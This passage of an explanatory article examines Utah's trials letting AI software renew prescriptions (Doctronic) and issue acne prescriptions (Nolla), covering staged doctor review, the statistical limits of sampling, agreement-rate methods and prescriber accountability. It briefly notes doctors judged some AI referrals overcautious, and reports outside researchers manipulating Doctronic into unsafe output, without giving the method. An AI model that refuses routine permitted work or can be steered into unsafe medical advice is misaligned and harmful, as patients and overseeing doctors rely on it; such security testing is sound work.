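Doctors check fewer renewals as the trial goes on. In October 2026 Utah approved a similar arrangement for the company Nolla Health, whose app can issue a patient's first prescription for acne creams and gels:

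| Stage | Doctronic's renewals | Nolla's acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors check every prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctors check every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Doctors check a monthly sample | 5% to 10% | At least 10% |

Eleven of the licensing board's 14 members signed a letter in April asking the state to suspend Doctronic's trial. The state refused the next day. Officials said in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the trial was safe because a doctor still reviewed every renewal. That answers the objection only for the first stage, because the later stages no longer require a doctor to review every renewal.

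The numbers in the table also limit what the trial can show. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If they found none among all 1,250, it could still be as high as about 0.24%. At that rate, a service with 10,000 renewals a month would issue 24 dangerous ones, and doctors checking a 5% to 10% sample would expect to see only one or two of them. They would find even those only after the patient had received the drug, although a 90-day prescription may leave time to stop it.

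### What the first results show

Utah published results for the first five months, when doctors were still checking everything. Of every 100 renewal requests, Doctronic's software recommended approving 72 and referred 28 to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with about 66 of the 72 recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other six. They considered about nine of the 28 referrals overcautious, TechTarget reports.

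A second doctor then reviewed the disputed renewals. The agreement rate rises from 91% to 97% if a renewal counts as appropriate when either doctor approved it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. This method can only raise the rate, because no second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had approved. Two doctors who each objected to 9% of renewals at random would produce a rate of about 99%. A fairer check would also send some of the approved renewals to a second doctor.

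Whether a company passes could depend on which verdict is used to calculate its agreement rate. Nolla has to reach at least 95% agreement before doctors check less, and its app must never miss a case that requires immediate referral. Doctronic's agreement lists this rate as a benchmark but doesn't set a minimum. Under Nolla's threshold, Doctronic would fail on the first doctor's verdict (91%) but pass on the combined one (97%).

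Agreement is also a poor measure of errors that the software and the doctor would both miss. The doctors judged each renewal from information the software had gathered. If a patient on apixaban didn't know that their kidney function had worsened, both could approve the old dose, and the renewal would count as a success. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to make the trial conditional on access to the patient's existing health record, which would provide information that doesn't depend on the patient's memory. The American College of Physicians likewise argues that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently.

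The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and the sample was small, although the state has started an independent review. About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious safety incidents and listed the disagreements between doctors and software as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. This is reassuring about the software and the doctors together, but it is much weaker evidence about the software alone, because a doctor had to authorise every renewal.

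In 2026, outside researchers showed that deliberate manipulation could make Doctronic, an AI prescribing service, produce unsafe output. Utah's office acknowledged that the test had found potential vulnerabilities, but judged that the trial's safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely. Doctors who check ordinary renewals might not discover such weaknesses, so security testing is needed even when doctors usually agree with the AI.

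After seven months the trial was still in its first stage. Fierce Healthcare describes the second stage as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients. If doctors made only a tenth as many checks and found no errors, the highest error rate consistent with that result would be ten times as high.

### Accountability when no doctor decides

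The Utah agreement separates company accountability from clinician accountability, which usually go together. Patients who are harmed can still sue Doctronic, and the company is responsible for monitoring its system. But the state has promised not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, as long as the clinician had no direct contact with the patient or another provider.

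The promise is reasonable, because it would be unfair to punish someone for a decision they never saw. But it also means the name on the prescription no longer identifies someone who judged the treatment and answers to a board for it. Nolla's prescriptions will also carry a clinician's name, although no person writes them. Their records will show that an AI initiated them, which should at least keep pharmacists from assuming a doctor did.

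Michelle Mello of Stanford has criticised Doctronic's contract as unclear about the company's accountability if prescribing errors injure patients, TechTarget reports. She also warns that a company could change its product substantially after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Holland & Knight point out that the newer Utah agreements don't shield companies or their clinicians from liability or change the professional standard of care. It is less clear how a court would apply that standard when software made the decision. Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, lists liability and unlicensed practice among the issues people have asked the office to examine.

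The Federation of State Medical Boards (2026) has set up a workgroup to recommend how boards should regulate AI tools that work with little or no direct physician supervision. In Utah, Nolla met with the licensing board before its trial began, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews. Doctronic's early results, by contrast, came from doctors who worked for the company.
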